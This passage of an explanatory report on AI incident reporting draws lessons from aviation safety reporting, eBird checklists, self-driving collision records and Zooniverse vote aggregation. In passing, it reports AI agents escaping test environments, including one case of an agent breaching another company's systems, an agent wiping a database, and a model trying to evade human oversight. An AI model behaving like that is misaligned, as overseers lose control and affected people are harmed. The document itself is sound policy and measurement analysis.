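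### When the employer reads the report too

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union sign an agreement and appoint a joint committee to review reports. The FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002), an earlier version of the rules, required all the committee's representatives to agree on each decision, so the airline and the FAA could not outvote the union.

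If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no enforcement action over the violation it describes, according to Wyvern's *ASAP Client Guide* (2026). The committee can exclude a report and refer it for investigation, but a 2018 law, reprinted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, requires it to presume that reports qualify. Deadlines are also looser than NASA's, since the committee decides how much a late report matters under the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020).

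Some of these reports are "sole-source", meaning the report is the only evidence of the event. The regulator loses very little by forgiving these reporters, since without the report it would have had no case and would not have known about the hazard.

ASAP's advantage is that the people who read the reports can also change the airline's training or procedures. NASA, which has a rival system to defend, warns that employees may be less frank when their company will read what they write, and that a company may suppress information that embarrasses it or helps a competitor. If a company doesn't share its reports, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened with United's near miss in 1974. Most ASAPs now share their reports with ASRS.

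ASAP counts are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a programme for smaller operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation attributes the drop to better training and a quieter season, but concedes that members may simply have been reporting less.

### A chatbot user has no licence to lose

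Reynard says people write to ASRS to protect themselves and to make flying safer. Most chatbot users don't need that protection. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot has no licence for the government to suspend and has probably broken no rule. Users also know less than pilots about what went wrong. A pilot can explain what the crew believed and why, whereas a user sees the chatbot's answer but usually not the hidden instructions or model version behind it.

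That leaves the wish to help others and how easy it is to report. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product, in which 81% complained to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most of their reports will go to the company whose app they were using. China has required generative AI providers to offer a complaint channel since 2023. Wei and Heim found that elsewhere not every developer had one, and that existing forms did not always include a question about what harm had occurred. Unlike drug manufacturers, chatbot companies have no general duty to pass these complaints on to a regulator.

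Staff at AI developers, and at firms that use AI agents, resemble pilots much more closely. An engineer whose agent wiped a database knows what the agent could access, what instructions it had and what its logs contain. But an engineer who fears blame usually fears the employer rather than a regulator, so a government promise to waive penalties would help little. Confidentiality like that of ASRS would help more, because an airline that reads an ASRS report can't easily tell which of its crews wrote it.

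Confidentiality would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly into Los Angeles, but perhaps only one team has run a particular test on an unreleased model. To hide that team's identity, an analyst might have to remove so much detail that nobody could learn from the report.

Wei and Heim are also unsure whether the aviation model would work for AI. AI companies compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical information about their models. They have almost no unions, and unions help run ASAP. AI harms are also spread across many industries, while ASRS covers only aviation.

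America's railways have tried to copy ASRS with their Confidential Close Call Reporting System. NASA runs both systems, so the receiver is just as independent. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some of those later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. This suggests that an independent receiver, though it may be necessary, is not enough.

### Why companies avoid keeping records

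The AI Incident Database's founder expected companies to become major contributors, but they haven't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability. A person suing for damages must show harm, and a good incident record describes the harm candidly and explains its cause. The person's lawyers can demand such records before trial, in a process called discovery, so a company that investigates its failures carefully may be creating evidence against itself.

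McGregor thinks this danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits are pending. Families have also brought product liability claims over chatbots. Companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

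This is the informed opinion of someone who has worked on the problem for eight years, rather than a measurement. Evidence from other fields is consistent with it. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery, though survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

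McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor argues that governments should begin with AI security incidents and clearly label them as security incidents. Governments already run databases of software vulnerabilities, which companies broadly accept, and a record of security flaws is less threatening than one of injuries. Once a government has the staff and routines in place, it could move on to other kinds of harm.

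Both suggestions are practical, but each has a drawback. Internal collection alone would leave AI companies roughly where United Airlines was in October 1974, able to warn only their own people. Starting with security would delay coverage of many of the incidents that now fill the public databases, including chatbots that encourage self-harm. McGregor would clearly prefer a shared system and offers these as steps that are politically possible now.

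### Near misses, safe harbours and a neutral receiver

Near misses may be the easiest incidents to start with. Nobody has been harmed, so there is usually no lawsuit, and Reynard gave this as one reason pilots talk so freely about them. They are also common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Some legal risk remains, because a file of near misses could later help prove that a company knew about a danger and carried on anyway.

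*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur while they are training a model, testing it or using it internally. The brief followed several cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said that case did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

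GovAI proposes independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. To encourage early and honest reports, it also suggests piloting safe harbours, which are rules that protect people or companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions.

It is hard to require people to report and still get candid reports. Most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary, and Reynard thought that mandatory systems bring in more reports but shallower ones, from people who only fill in the blanks. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer much. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, as in aviation.

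Two pending bills in Congress happen to divide the work this way. H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would have NIST, the federal standards institute, develop a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, and it went to the House science committee. Republicans on the committee describe a national database of vulnerabilities and failures, with common definitions and technical standards. McGregor welcomed the bill's voluntary approach and attention to definitions, but expected a political fight over what companies would have to report.

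Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* would instead require certain developers to report some dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. A model trying to evade human oversight is one example, according to PYMNTS, a trade publication.

NIST could plausibly play NASA's role, since it writes standards and does not punish companies. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which would receive the mandatory reports under Moran's bill, and pilots' trust in ASRS depends on NASA being separate from the FAA. The committee's summary of H.R. 9333 also does not mention any protection for people who report, which the FAA offered pilots from the start.

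### What protection costs

Protecting people who report can also protect negligence. ASRS openly allows this. A careless pilot who reports to NASA in time can avoid a fine that an equally careless pilot who stays silent would have to pay. With AI, a company seeking the same protection might have skipped a safety test to launch sooner, and people outside the company might have been harmed as a result.

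Accountability can also make people safer. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. We also can't assume that companies will be honest once they feel secure. When American regulators investigated possible car defects, manufacturers gave misleading answers. They denied that the problems affected safety, though one later recalled its cars for the same fault.

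Aviation limits the protection it gives people who report their own mistakes. In 1979, after some controversy, the FAA narrowed its waiver for ASRS reporters. Reynard believed the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. People kept reporting after the change. ASRS averaged about 1,300 reports a month over its first 19 years, roughly three times its early rate, so a safe harbour can evidently exclude the worst conduct without deterring other reporters.

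Giving AI companies the same terms as pilots would still be a mistake. The five-year condition works for an individual who rarely breaks a rule, but a chatbot provider with hundreds of millions of users could use up its one waiver in a day. "Inadvertent" is also hard to apply to a company. No one at the company intends any particular harmful answer, but someone decided to release a model known to give harmful answers occasionally.

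The FAA's policy towards companies is a better precedent. The agency takes no enforcement action when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause. GovAI's proposals would similarly require developers to plan repairs and someone to check that they made them.

The deterrent that McGregor describes remains, because the FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties and doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. Congress could shield AI incident reports from discovery, but injured people might then lose the best evidence of what went wrong. A narrower rule would keep the report itself out of court and leave the underlying logs available to both sides. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since NASA destroys the pilot's account but doesn't control the flight data recorder. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. With the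 report protected, an engineer could explain a failure frankly to an independent receiver, and the company would still be accountable for what its logs showed.

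## How eBird turns birdwatchers' sightings into rates

Waivers and confidentiality bring in more reports, but nobody can tell from them how often pilots make mistakes, because uneventful flights aren't reported to NASA. Birdwatchers also report uneventful outings, and many of the lists they send to eBird contain only common birds. Ecologists need those lists to work out how often people find a species when they look for it.

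### What makes a checklist complete

A birdwatcher filling in an eBird checklist records the place, date, starting time, duration, distance travelled and number of people in the party. They list the species they found and then say whether the list includes every species they could identify. If it does, and finding birds was the main purpose of the outing, the checklist is complete.

A complete checklist has to include every species the birdwatcher identified, so a list of only the day's highlights is incomplete, and so is one that leaves out feral pigeons they identified. eBird's *What does 'birding was your primary purpose' mean?* explains that people don't have to know every bird or count every individual, and that detecting everything present is "pretty much impossible".

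This rule makes a species' absence from a list evidence. If a complete checklist has no wood thrush, somebody looked for birds for a known length of time and didn't find a wood thrush, or at least didn't recognise one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birdwatchers submit 200 complete checklists from one county in May and 30 of them include a wood thrush, an *encounter rate* of 15%. If twice as many people go out the following May and 60 of their 400 lists include the bird, the rate is still 15%, but someone who had only the sightings would see them double and think thrushes had become more common.

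eBird also accepts "incidental" sightings, such as a golden eagle that flies over during football practice. The sighting shows that an eagle was there. It can't contribute to a rate, because nobody recorded the football practices without eagles. eBird suggests that the observer could stay for five minutes, look for other birds and submit a proper count instead. That advice has a drawback, since eagles will appear on too many lists if people start counting because they have just seen one.

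Only complete checklists feed eBird Status and Trends, the project's maps and population estimates. Almost everything in the public AI incident databases is incidental in eBird's sense, like an eagle someone happens to notice at football practice. For example, there is a report of William Baude's deleted lecture notes, but no record of the editing sessions in which Claude left users' files alone.

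### Filters, reviewers and plausible mistakes

Complete checklists can still contain errors, so eBird's software compares each entry with the largest number of that species expected at that place on that date. In Lubbock County, Texas, for example, it flags more than ten Chihuahuan ravens, more than 50 horned larks in June, a barn swallow in midwinter and a common raven at any time of year. The observer immediately sees a request for details. eBird tells people not to delete the entry or lower the count just because the software flagged it.

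Volunteers who know the local birds set these limits, and in some regions they update them every week. A flagged sighting stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer has looked at the notes, photographs or recordings. Reviewers ask for more evidence for a species never recorded in the region than for a common bird out of season. They can't change what the observer wrote, but if the evidence is too weak they mark the sighting "unconfirmed", and only the observer can see it.

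Reviewers check the reported effort as well as the birds. The software hides most checklists that cover more than 50 miles, because they don't show where along the route the birds were. Reviewers hide a second list by the same person for the same outing. Whenever volunteers change a filter, eBird runs all the region's old records through it, so a birdwatcher may get an email about a sighting from years ago.

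AI databases could copy eBird's review process fairly easily, but not its filters. Lubbock's volunteers know roughly how many horned larks to expect in June, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many files to expect a particular agent to delete in a given month, so an editor can't tell whether a reported number is unusual.

The filters also miss mistakes that look plausible. A beginner who confuses two common sparrows probably won't exceed the limit for either species. In *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data*, Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues (2021) expect that such errors won't undermine maps of a species' range but may distort estimates of how common it is there. They add that eBird doesn't collect the information needed to estimate how often these errors happen.

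### What an empty checklist is worth

A checklist without a species is weak evidence that the species is absent if the bird is hard to find. Ecologists therefore separate *occupancy*, the probability that a species is present at a site, from *detection probability*, the chance that an observer records it on one visit if it is there. The encounter rate is their product, so a bird that lives in half of all marshes and is recorded on 30% of visits to those marshes will appear on 15% of all marsh checklists.

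Take that marsh bird as an invented case. Someone visits a marsh five times, submits five complete checklists and never records it. The chance of missing it on one visit is 0.7 if it lives there, so the chance of missing it on all five is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

Five visits to a marsh where the bird lives would produce five empty checklists 17% of the time. If the bird lives in half of 1,000 marshes, five visits to each would produce five empty checklists at about 84 of the 500 occupied marshes and at all 500 of the others. The bird is therefore present at about 84 of the 584 marshes with five empty checklists, or about 14%. Five empty checklists lower the probability that the bird is present from 50% to 14%, which is useful but far from proof of absence.

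With a detection probability of 0.05, the same five empty lists would lower it only to about 44%. Many AI harms, such as a hiring tool's hidden bias, are probably closer to this case, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they aren't happening.

Researchers can estimate detection probability from repeated visits, again using capture-recapture but with two visits in place of two lists. Suppose two people visit each of the 1,000 marshes on different days. The first records the bird at 150 marshes, and the second records it at 45 of those 150. The second visitor therefore found the bird at 30% of the marshes where it was known to be present. If the second visitor also found it at 105 marshes where the first had missed it, the two recorded it at 255 marshes in total. With a 30% chance of detection on each visit, two visits should find the bird at 51% of occupied marshes (1 − 0.7 × 0.7),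 so the estimated number of occupied marshes is 255 divided by 0.51, or 500.

An *occupancy model* does this for many sites at once and lets the detection probability vary with factors such as the time of day and the length of the visit. The simplest kind assumes that the bird doesn't move in or out between visits and that nobody reports one that isn't there. To check their occupancy estimates, Johnston and colleagues used only sites where the combined visits had at least a 90% chance of revealing the species. If each visit had a 30% chance, that would take seven visits.

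### Correcting for effort and skill

In eBird's *Using birdwatcher expertise to make every bird count*, a researcher who is still learning some species explains that a "complete" list is complete only for the observer who made it. A beginner's complete list may omit half the birds an expert would have found in the same wood. *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling, Johnston and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to measure this difference without testing anyone.

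Kelling and colleagues used complete checklists from six regions of the United States between 2004 and 2012. As an outing gets longer, the number of species on the list rises quickly at first and then levels off, and it rises faster for better observers. The researchers fitted this curve for each person, allowing for habitat, season, time of day, distance and party size. A person's skill score is the number of species they would be predicted to report on the same imaginary outing, a one-hour walk of one kilometre starting at 7 a.m. on 1 September.

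The scores seem to track observers' skill. Observers in the bottom quarter reported blue jays and great blue herons almost as often as those in the top quarter, but far fewer gulls, flycatchers and secretive marsh birds. Everyone the researchers knew to be an expert scored in the top quarter. Kelling and colleagues then added the score to 120 models that predicted which checklists would include a given species. On checklists that weren't used to fit the models, predictions improved in 93% of cases by one measure and 88% by another.

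People also recorded more species as they submitted more lists, though the gains slowed with practice. An analyst who ignored this could mistake birdwatchers' improving skill for an increase in birds. Analysts could make the same mistake with chatbots, because users who have learned to check citations will report more invented ones even if chatbots aren't inventing them more often.

A follow-up, *Estimates of observer expertise improve species distributions from citizen science data* (2017), found that reporting rates rose steadily with the skill score for 197 of 200 species. Skill affected detection about as much as the length of the outing did. But correcting for skill only slightly changed the estimates of where birds lived, so the correction may matter less in practice than the size of the effect suggests.

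Johnston and colleagues compared several corrections by removing or adding them one at a time. They used eBird lists from the coastal plain of the southeastern United States in 2018 to predict sightings in 2017. For the wood thrush, a common songbird, predictions based only on sightings or only on incomplete lists were much worse, and switching to complete lists improved them most. For the chuck-will's-widow, a camouflaged bird that calls at night, adding the effort details improved predictions most, which makes sense because even a complete list made at eleven in the morning provides almost no evidence about a nocturnal bird.

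Birdwatchers travel further to places with rarer species, but correcting for where they go made little difference in *Estimating species distributions from spatially biased citizen science data* (Johnston, Moran and colleagues, 2020). Occupancy estimates from biased and unbiased data agreed on average across 138 species, though they may have disagreed for individual species.

### How the results compare with structured surveys

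The North American Breeding Bird Survey is the standard check on eBird in the United States and Canada. Its observers follow a fixed plan of three-minute counts at stops along 25-mile routes.

*Using opportunistic citizen science data to estimate avian population trends* (Horns, Adler and Şekercioğlu, 2018) estimated trends for 574 species from eBird. The researchers used the number of species on each list as a rough measure of the observer's skill and effort, instead of the full set of effort details. Their trends differed from those of formal surveys by an average of 0.4% a year, a small gap that would compound to about 10% over 25 years. The formal surveys showed 54% of species declining, compared with 48% in the eBird estimates. The estimates improved little beyond 10,000 checklists, which the researchers suggest as the minimum.

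*Same view through a different lens* (Robinson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison, covering 5,577 combinations of species and region between 2012 and 2022. The median difference between the eBird and survey trends was 0.02%. The two sources showed statistically significant trends in opposite directions in only 1.3% of combinations.

The 1.3% makes the agreement look better than it is. For 81% of the combinations, the survey's own estimate was too uncertain to show whether the population was rising or falling, so those cases could never have counted as contradictions. That leaves at most 19% that could, which means that where both sources showed a clear trend, at least about 7% of the combinations had trends in opposite directions. This is still good agreement for data from people who choose when and where they watch birds.

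Boersch Supan (2019) found weaker agreement in Britain between BirdTrack, a less structured recording scheme, and the country's own Breeding Bird Survey. Year-to-year changes in how often people reported a species matched the direction of the survey's trends for 90 of 141 species. The simple models used for BirdTrack allowed for the effort behind each list but not for people's preference for certain places. Recording effort therefore doesn't guarantee reliable trends, but the American results show that it can produce them with enough lists and careful models.

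### Self-driving cars in two sets of records

Reports of AI incidents usually come without a record of effort. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because the state requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these records to check what the AI Incident Database (AIID) could show on its own in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Their co-authors include AIID founder Sean McGregor and Simon Mylius of the MIT tracker.

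Over 85 months, the AIID had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly totals was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting didn't explain the weak correlation. Shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, at a lag of two months, which was not statistically significant.

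Abraham and colleagues also wanted to know whether the two sources would lead a regulator to the same conclusion. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases for a type of incident:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated (frequent, with no effective controls)
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

A set of rules assigned each month to a phase according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The AIID and California data led to the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa allows for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been. Given how often each phase appeared in the two series, chance alone would have produced 9.7% agreement:

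(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

At 0.062, the agreement is barely better than chance.

Part of this failure was inevitable. The rules labelled 46 of the 85 months "no evidenced occurrence" because the AIID had no incident in them, and no month in the California series received that label. The two sets of labels could therefore have agreed in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, or a third, which is better than the 15.3% across all 85 months but still poor.

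The two sources also differ in coverage, since the AIID series includes incidents outside California and some that are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A fairer test would compare only Californian collisions and match them one by one to find what share reached the AIID. Two smaller problems are that the dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months, not 85, and that the stated minimum of zero collisions conflicts with a remark that every month had at least one. Fixing these seems unlikely to turn the correlation of 0.123 into a strong one.

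Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. In the California records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase, which was not statistically significant, to media coverage. Someone who relied on the AIID would have had no sign that a major source of collisions was gone.

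### Adjusting for miles, delays and headlines

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the AIID's counts with three adjustments, the most important of which is for exposure. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AIID has 39 self-driving incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat while the rate per mile gradually fell. They take this to mean that the growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents.

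That may be right, but the evidence is weak. If the true rate had been constant, random variation would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Because the incidents come from the AIID, the result is a rate of publicised incidents, which could fall because journalists lost interest in minor crashes. Abraham and colleagues note that 1.67 is close to the American average for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but they rightly warn against the comparison. The AIID includes software faults and near misses that no human driver would report to the police.

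*Nowcasting* adjusts for reporting delay by estimating how many recent incidents have yet to be reported. If half of all incidents usually reach the database within a month and it has five from last month, the estimated total for that month is ten. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of that average. Late reports are a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the database as an early warning, since an apparent fall in recent incidents may only mean that the reports haven't come in.

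The third adjustment tries to remove stimulated reporting, using Google searches as a measure of public attention. Abraham and colleagues applied it to their other case, deepfakes, but not to the self-driving data, because they judged that bursts of coverage after a crash were too short to bias it. That judgment fits poorly with their own account of Cruise.

For deepfakes, they had 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 but no equivalent of miles driven. Instead, they counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake projects. They halved the weight of a star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. After these adjustments, they concluded that the risk had jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023.

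The jump survived many changes to the settings, but its date moved to as early as September 2021 in some versions. I would trust the general shape more than the date, and neither very far. -

GitHub stars are a poor measure of deepfake use. Many people star a project without ever making a deepfake, and people who use commercial apps leave no star. Between February and September 2025 the AIID recorded a record 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, yet the adjusted risk fell back to about its historical average because the number of stars had multiplied. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether deepfakes had become safer or the denominator had just grown faster. Their model of expected incidents also included a smooth growth curve over time, so the expected count may have included some of the real growth in risk they were trying to detect.

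Even the final label required judgment. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes have been "endemic and mitigated" since March 2022. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead because, they argued, nobody had shown that any measure permanently reduced the risk.

### The experts had seen the answers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine the phase, and that panels of experts should use the statistics to decide it. People already want such verdicts. An AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found it on an industrial scale.

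To show that experts could do better, they reasoned through the self-driving case themselves. They set aside incidents outside California and those involving Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car. They assumed companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so incidents would mostly follow miles driven. Then they read the reports for signs of cars arriving or leaving, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They say this identified two of the most important shifts in the California data.

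This is a demonstration rather than a test, because there was no separate panel and the people doing the reasoning had already analysed the California records they were trying to match. The match is also loose, since the nearest shifts their software found in those records were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the events they had chosen.

A bigger problem is the assumption that cars don't become more dangerous per mile. A panel that assumes this can't discover an increase in danger, which is what a regulator would most want to learn from it. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reasoning can be used to find changes in deployment but not in underlying risk.

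A proper trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several experts the AIID reports for a technology whose official records they hadn't seen, and have them write down the phases and dates before anyone opened those records. A second group could do the same without the AIID reports. If both groups did equally well, the reports would be adding nothing to the experts' general knowledge.

### A complete checklist for AI

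The closest AI equivalent of eBird would be a panel of users who log their sessions whether or not anything goes wrong. Each entry would list the product and version, the task, how long it took and what the system had permission to do. Users would also record every failure they noticed, including trivial ones. The panel could measure how often a chatbot invents a citation or an agent changes a file it should have left alone, and show whether an update made either more common.

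Such a panel would be much worse at finding rare dangers. Suppose 2,000 people each log 1,000 sessions in a year, or two million in total. A failure that happens once in a million sessions would appear twice on average, but there is a 14% chance that it wouldn't appear at all. If it didn't, we could only be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.5 per million. In a product with a billion sessions a day, a rate of 1.5 per million would mean 1,500 failures daily.

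Birdwatchers also enjoy keeping lists, but few people would enjoy logging an afternoon of uneventful spreadsheet work, so software would have to record the sessions automatically. Otherwise participants would start logging after something had gone wrong, like a birdwatcher who starts a count because an eagle has appeared.

Donated chat histories would avoid most of that work. Researchers would need to ask donors whether they had included every conversation from the period, much as eBird asks birdwatchers whether their checklists are complete. Some donors may delete embarrassing conversations first, and those may be the ones that matter most. People who agree to donate may also differ from those who don't.

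Donated transcripts have an advantage over birds because several people can examine exactly the same evidence. If one reader finds 50 failures and another independently finds 30 of them, the second reader's detection probability is about 60%. That estimate is probably too high for failures in general, because both readers will tend to spot the obvious ones. Neither reader can see what the user did after closing the chat, so this method measures bad answers better than it measures harm.

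Developers could supply exposure data most easily, by publishing how much people use their products. But a total number of users or messages would be too crude for most purposes. A researcher studying accidents like Baude's would need a count of file-editing tasks for each version of the product. The unit matters too, because an agent that works unsupervised for eight hours and a chatbot that answers one question might each count as a single session. A company could pick whichever unit made its product look safest, so an outside auditor would have to check the figures.

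Usage totals also wouldn't fix the gaps in the reports. On eBird, the same person reports the sightings and the effort, and confirms that nothing was left out. Dividing AIID incidents by a developer's usage figures would give the number of *publicised* incidents per session, which would still rise and fall with news coverage. A modest panel could help by estimating what share of failures people report publicly. At least for failures common enough for the panel to see, researchers could then combine that estimate with the developer's totals, which cover far more use than any panel could.

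## How reliable volunteers are, and how their judgments are checked

Even with perfect exposure figures, an incident rate can be wrong if the incidents are mislabeled. Someone has to read each report and decide whether it describes harm, a near miss or something that has little to do with AI, and any single reader will sometimes be wrong. Zooniverse, where volunteers classify images for researchers, reduces such mistakes by having many people classify the same image.

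### Five votes on one image

Zooniverse's software shows an image to one volunteer after another until it has enough answers, then retires the image. The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote.

Suppose five volunteers each say whether a photograph contains a leopard. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

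- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

By majority vote, five mediocre volunteers can match one very good one. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. That figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right, counting the 10 ways to choose which three are right and the 5 ways to choose which four.

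That 94% is much less useful when the target is rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a leopard, the vote finds 94 of them. It also wrongly reports a leopard in 5.8% of the other 9,900, which adds 573 false positives. Only 94 of the 667 positive verdicts, or 14%, are correct.

Requiring all five volunteers to agree would raise that to 91% but would miss two-thirds of the leopards. A better option is to send the 667 photographs to five new volunteers. If their mistakes were unrelated to the first group's, the second vote would keep 89 real leopards and 33 false ones, so 73% of its positive verdicts would be correct. In practice the percentage would be lower, because a spotted log that three people mistook for a leopard will probably fool others.

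A filter that searches a large volume of news for AI incidents can let through many irrelevant articles even if it rarely makes mistakes. The OECD's monitor starts from more than 150,000 articles a day, so wrongly accepting one in a thousand would let through about 150 irrelevant ones daily.

### Test images and running scores

A majority vote gives a beginner's answer the same weight as an expert's. Projects can do better by mixing in test images whose answers they already know and giving more weight to volunteers who get those right.

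Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, uses this method to look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million judgments on some 430,000 images. Two in five of the images shown to a new volunteer were tests, and the share fell to one in ten as the volunteer gained experience. Some tests were real images with a simulated lens added, and others were images in which experts had found no lens. The site told volunteers immediately whether they had got a test right, so the tests also taught them what to look for.

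The software keeps two figures for each volunteer: how often they recognise a lens, and how often they recognise that there isn't one. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, give the formula that the project now uses. It adds one to the number of correct answers and two to the number of tests, then divides. A volunteer who has spotted all eight of the simulated lenses they were shown scores:

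(1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9

If the same volunteer has correctly rejected 17 of 18 empty images, that score is also 0.9. A newcomer starts at 0.5 on both scores, the same as someone guessing.

Each image has a running score too. In the latest search it starts at 0.05%, roughly the chance that a random image contains a lens. When our volunteer says "lens", the software multiplies the odds by nine, because this person says "lens" 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. Five such votes in a row would raise the score to 0.45%, 3.9%, 27%, 77% and then 97%. A "no lens" vote from the same person would divide the odds by nine. A newcomer's vote doesn't change the score. The software learns to reverse the votes of a volunteer who is always wrong, which makes them as useful as the votes of someone who is always right.

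The running score also saves effort. In the first search, the project stopped showing an image to volunteers once its score fell below one in ten million. About ten votes were usually enough to settle an image either way.

With weighted votes, Marshall and colleagues recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses with few false alarms. When they gave every vote the same weight, they never reached 80% in the first round, or 60% in a second round with harder images. But they had deliberately chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see, and test items measure skill only on similar items, so volunteers probably missed a larger share of the real lenses. For the same reason, Holloway and colleagues warn that a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance of a real lens.

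### Estimating skill without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, in which different people may record different answers for the same patient. Their method estimates the answers and each person's error rates together. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

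1. Guess every answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each person says yes when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use those rates, and the overall share of yes answers, to recalculate the probability that each answer is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Here is an invented example of step 3. Ann reports a leopard in 90% of images that contain one and 5% of images that don't. Ben and Cara are less reliable, and each reports a leopard in 60% of images that contain one and 30% of images that don't. Half of all the images contain leopards. For one image, Ann reports a leopard and the other two don't. The chance of those three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if there is a leopard, and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if there isn't. The probability of a leopard is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.0245),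 or 85%, even though the majority said no.

The method gives Ann a high rating because she tends to agree with other people it rates highly, and it never compares anyone's answers with the truth. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the method's key assumption, which is that once we know the true answer, one person's response tells us nothing more about another's. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends this assumption on the grounds that online volunteers generally don't know one another, so they can't influence each other's answers. But strangers can still make the same mistake for the same reason. If most volunteers mistook a galaxy's spiral arms for a lens, the method would rate the few who knew better as unreliable.

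### Snapshot Serengeti and the experts

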